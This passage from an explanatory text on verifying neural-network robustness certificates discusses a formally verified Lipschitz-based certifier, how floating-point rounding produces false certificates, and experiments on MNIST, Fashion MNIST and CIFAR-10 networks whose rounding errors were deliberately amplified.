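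**Formally verified certifiers.** A programmer can instead write a machine-checked proof, once, that the certifier's code is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray did this in 2025 for a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. The proof rules out bugs in the certifier's code, and the certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own rounding can't cause a false certificate either. The exact calculation took tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. The certifier still assumes that the network doesn't round, and Murray found false certificates caused by this assumption on all three networks tested.

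Murray's later certifier covers both kinds of rounding, and a calculation that tracks its own rounding errors cuts the time from tens of hours to about 20 seconds. The proof checker Rocq has verified the theory behind the certifier, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that people run. Murray developed both the proofs and the code with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but confidence in the Python depends on tests and Murray's own audit.

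### Does rounding matter only near the boundary?

One might object that rounding errors are tiny, so they can change a verdict only when the lowest margin is almost exactly zero, and that anyone who is worried can certify a slightly larger ball and then ignore them. In the hand-worked network at ε = 0.9, for example, the lowest margin is 0.2, so rounding errors of a millionth make no difference.

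Murray's experiments support this for ordinary networks. In single precision, the false certificates on the three networks had ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then attacked every certified test image at its standard radius, allowing only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, and found no false certificates, though the attack could have missed some. In half precision, the radii of the false certificates rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, which is still below the standard radii but no longer negligible.

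The size of rounding errors depends on the largest numbers in the calculation, so they can be large compared with the margin, contrary to what the reply assumes. In the sum that opened this section, rounding changes a result of 1 to 0 because the intermediate values are very large. A network can have the same problem and still classify images well. Murray changed the three networks to make their rounding errors about a million times larger, and each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 MNIST images, but an attack now found counterexamples for 24 of them at the standard radius. It also found counterexamples for 204 certified images on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

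The certifier could not distinguish these networks from the original ones because it does not account for rounding. A larger ball would not have been a reliable precaution either, because without a bound on the rounding errors, nobody knows how much larger it must be. The reply is therefore reasonable for a network the user trained normally, but not for one from an untrusted supplier.

Some tasks also produce borderline cases. A bisection search for r* tests radii closer and closer to the point where the lowest margin is zero, so the last digits of its result may depend on rounding. The 2025 competition suggests that borderline cases are not always rare in practice, because a tolerance of one millionth changed the verdict on hundreds of SobolBox's answers.

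Bugs, however, can also cause wrong results far from the boundary. When auto_LiRPA misinterpreted the pooling layers, the size of the error depended on the network and the input, so a small safety margin was not guaranteed to cover it.
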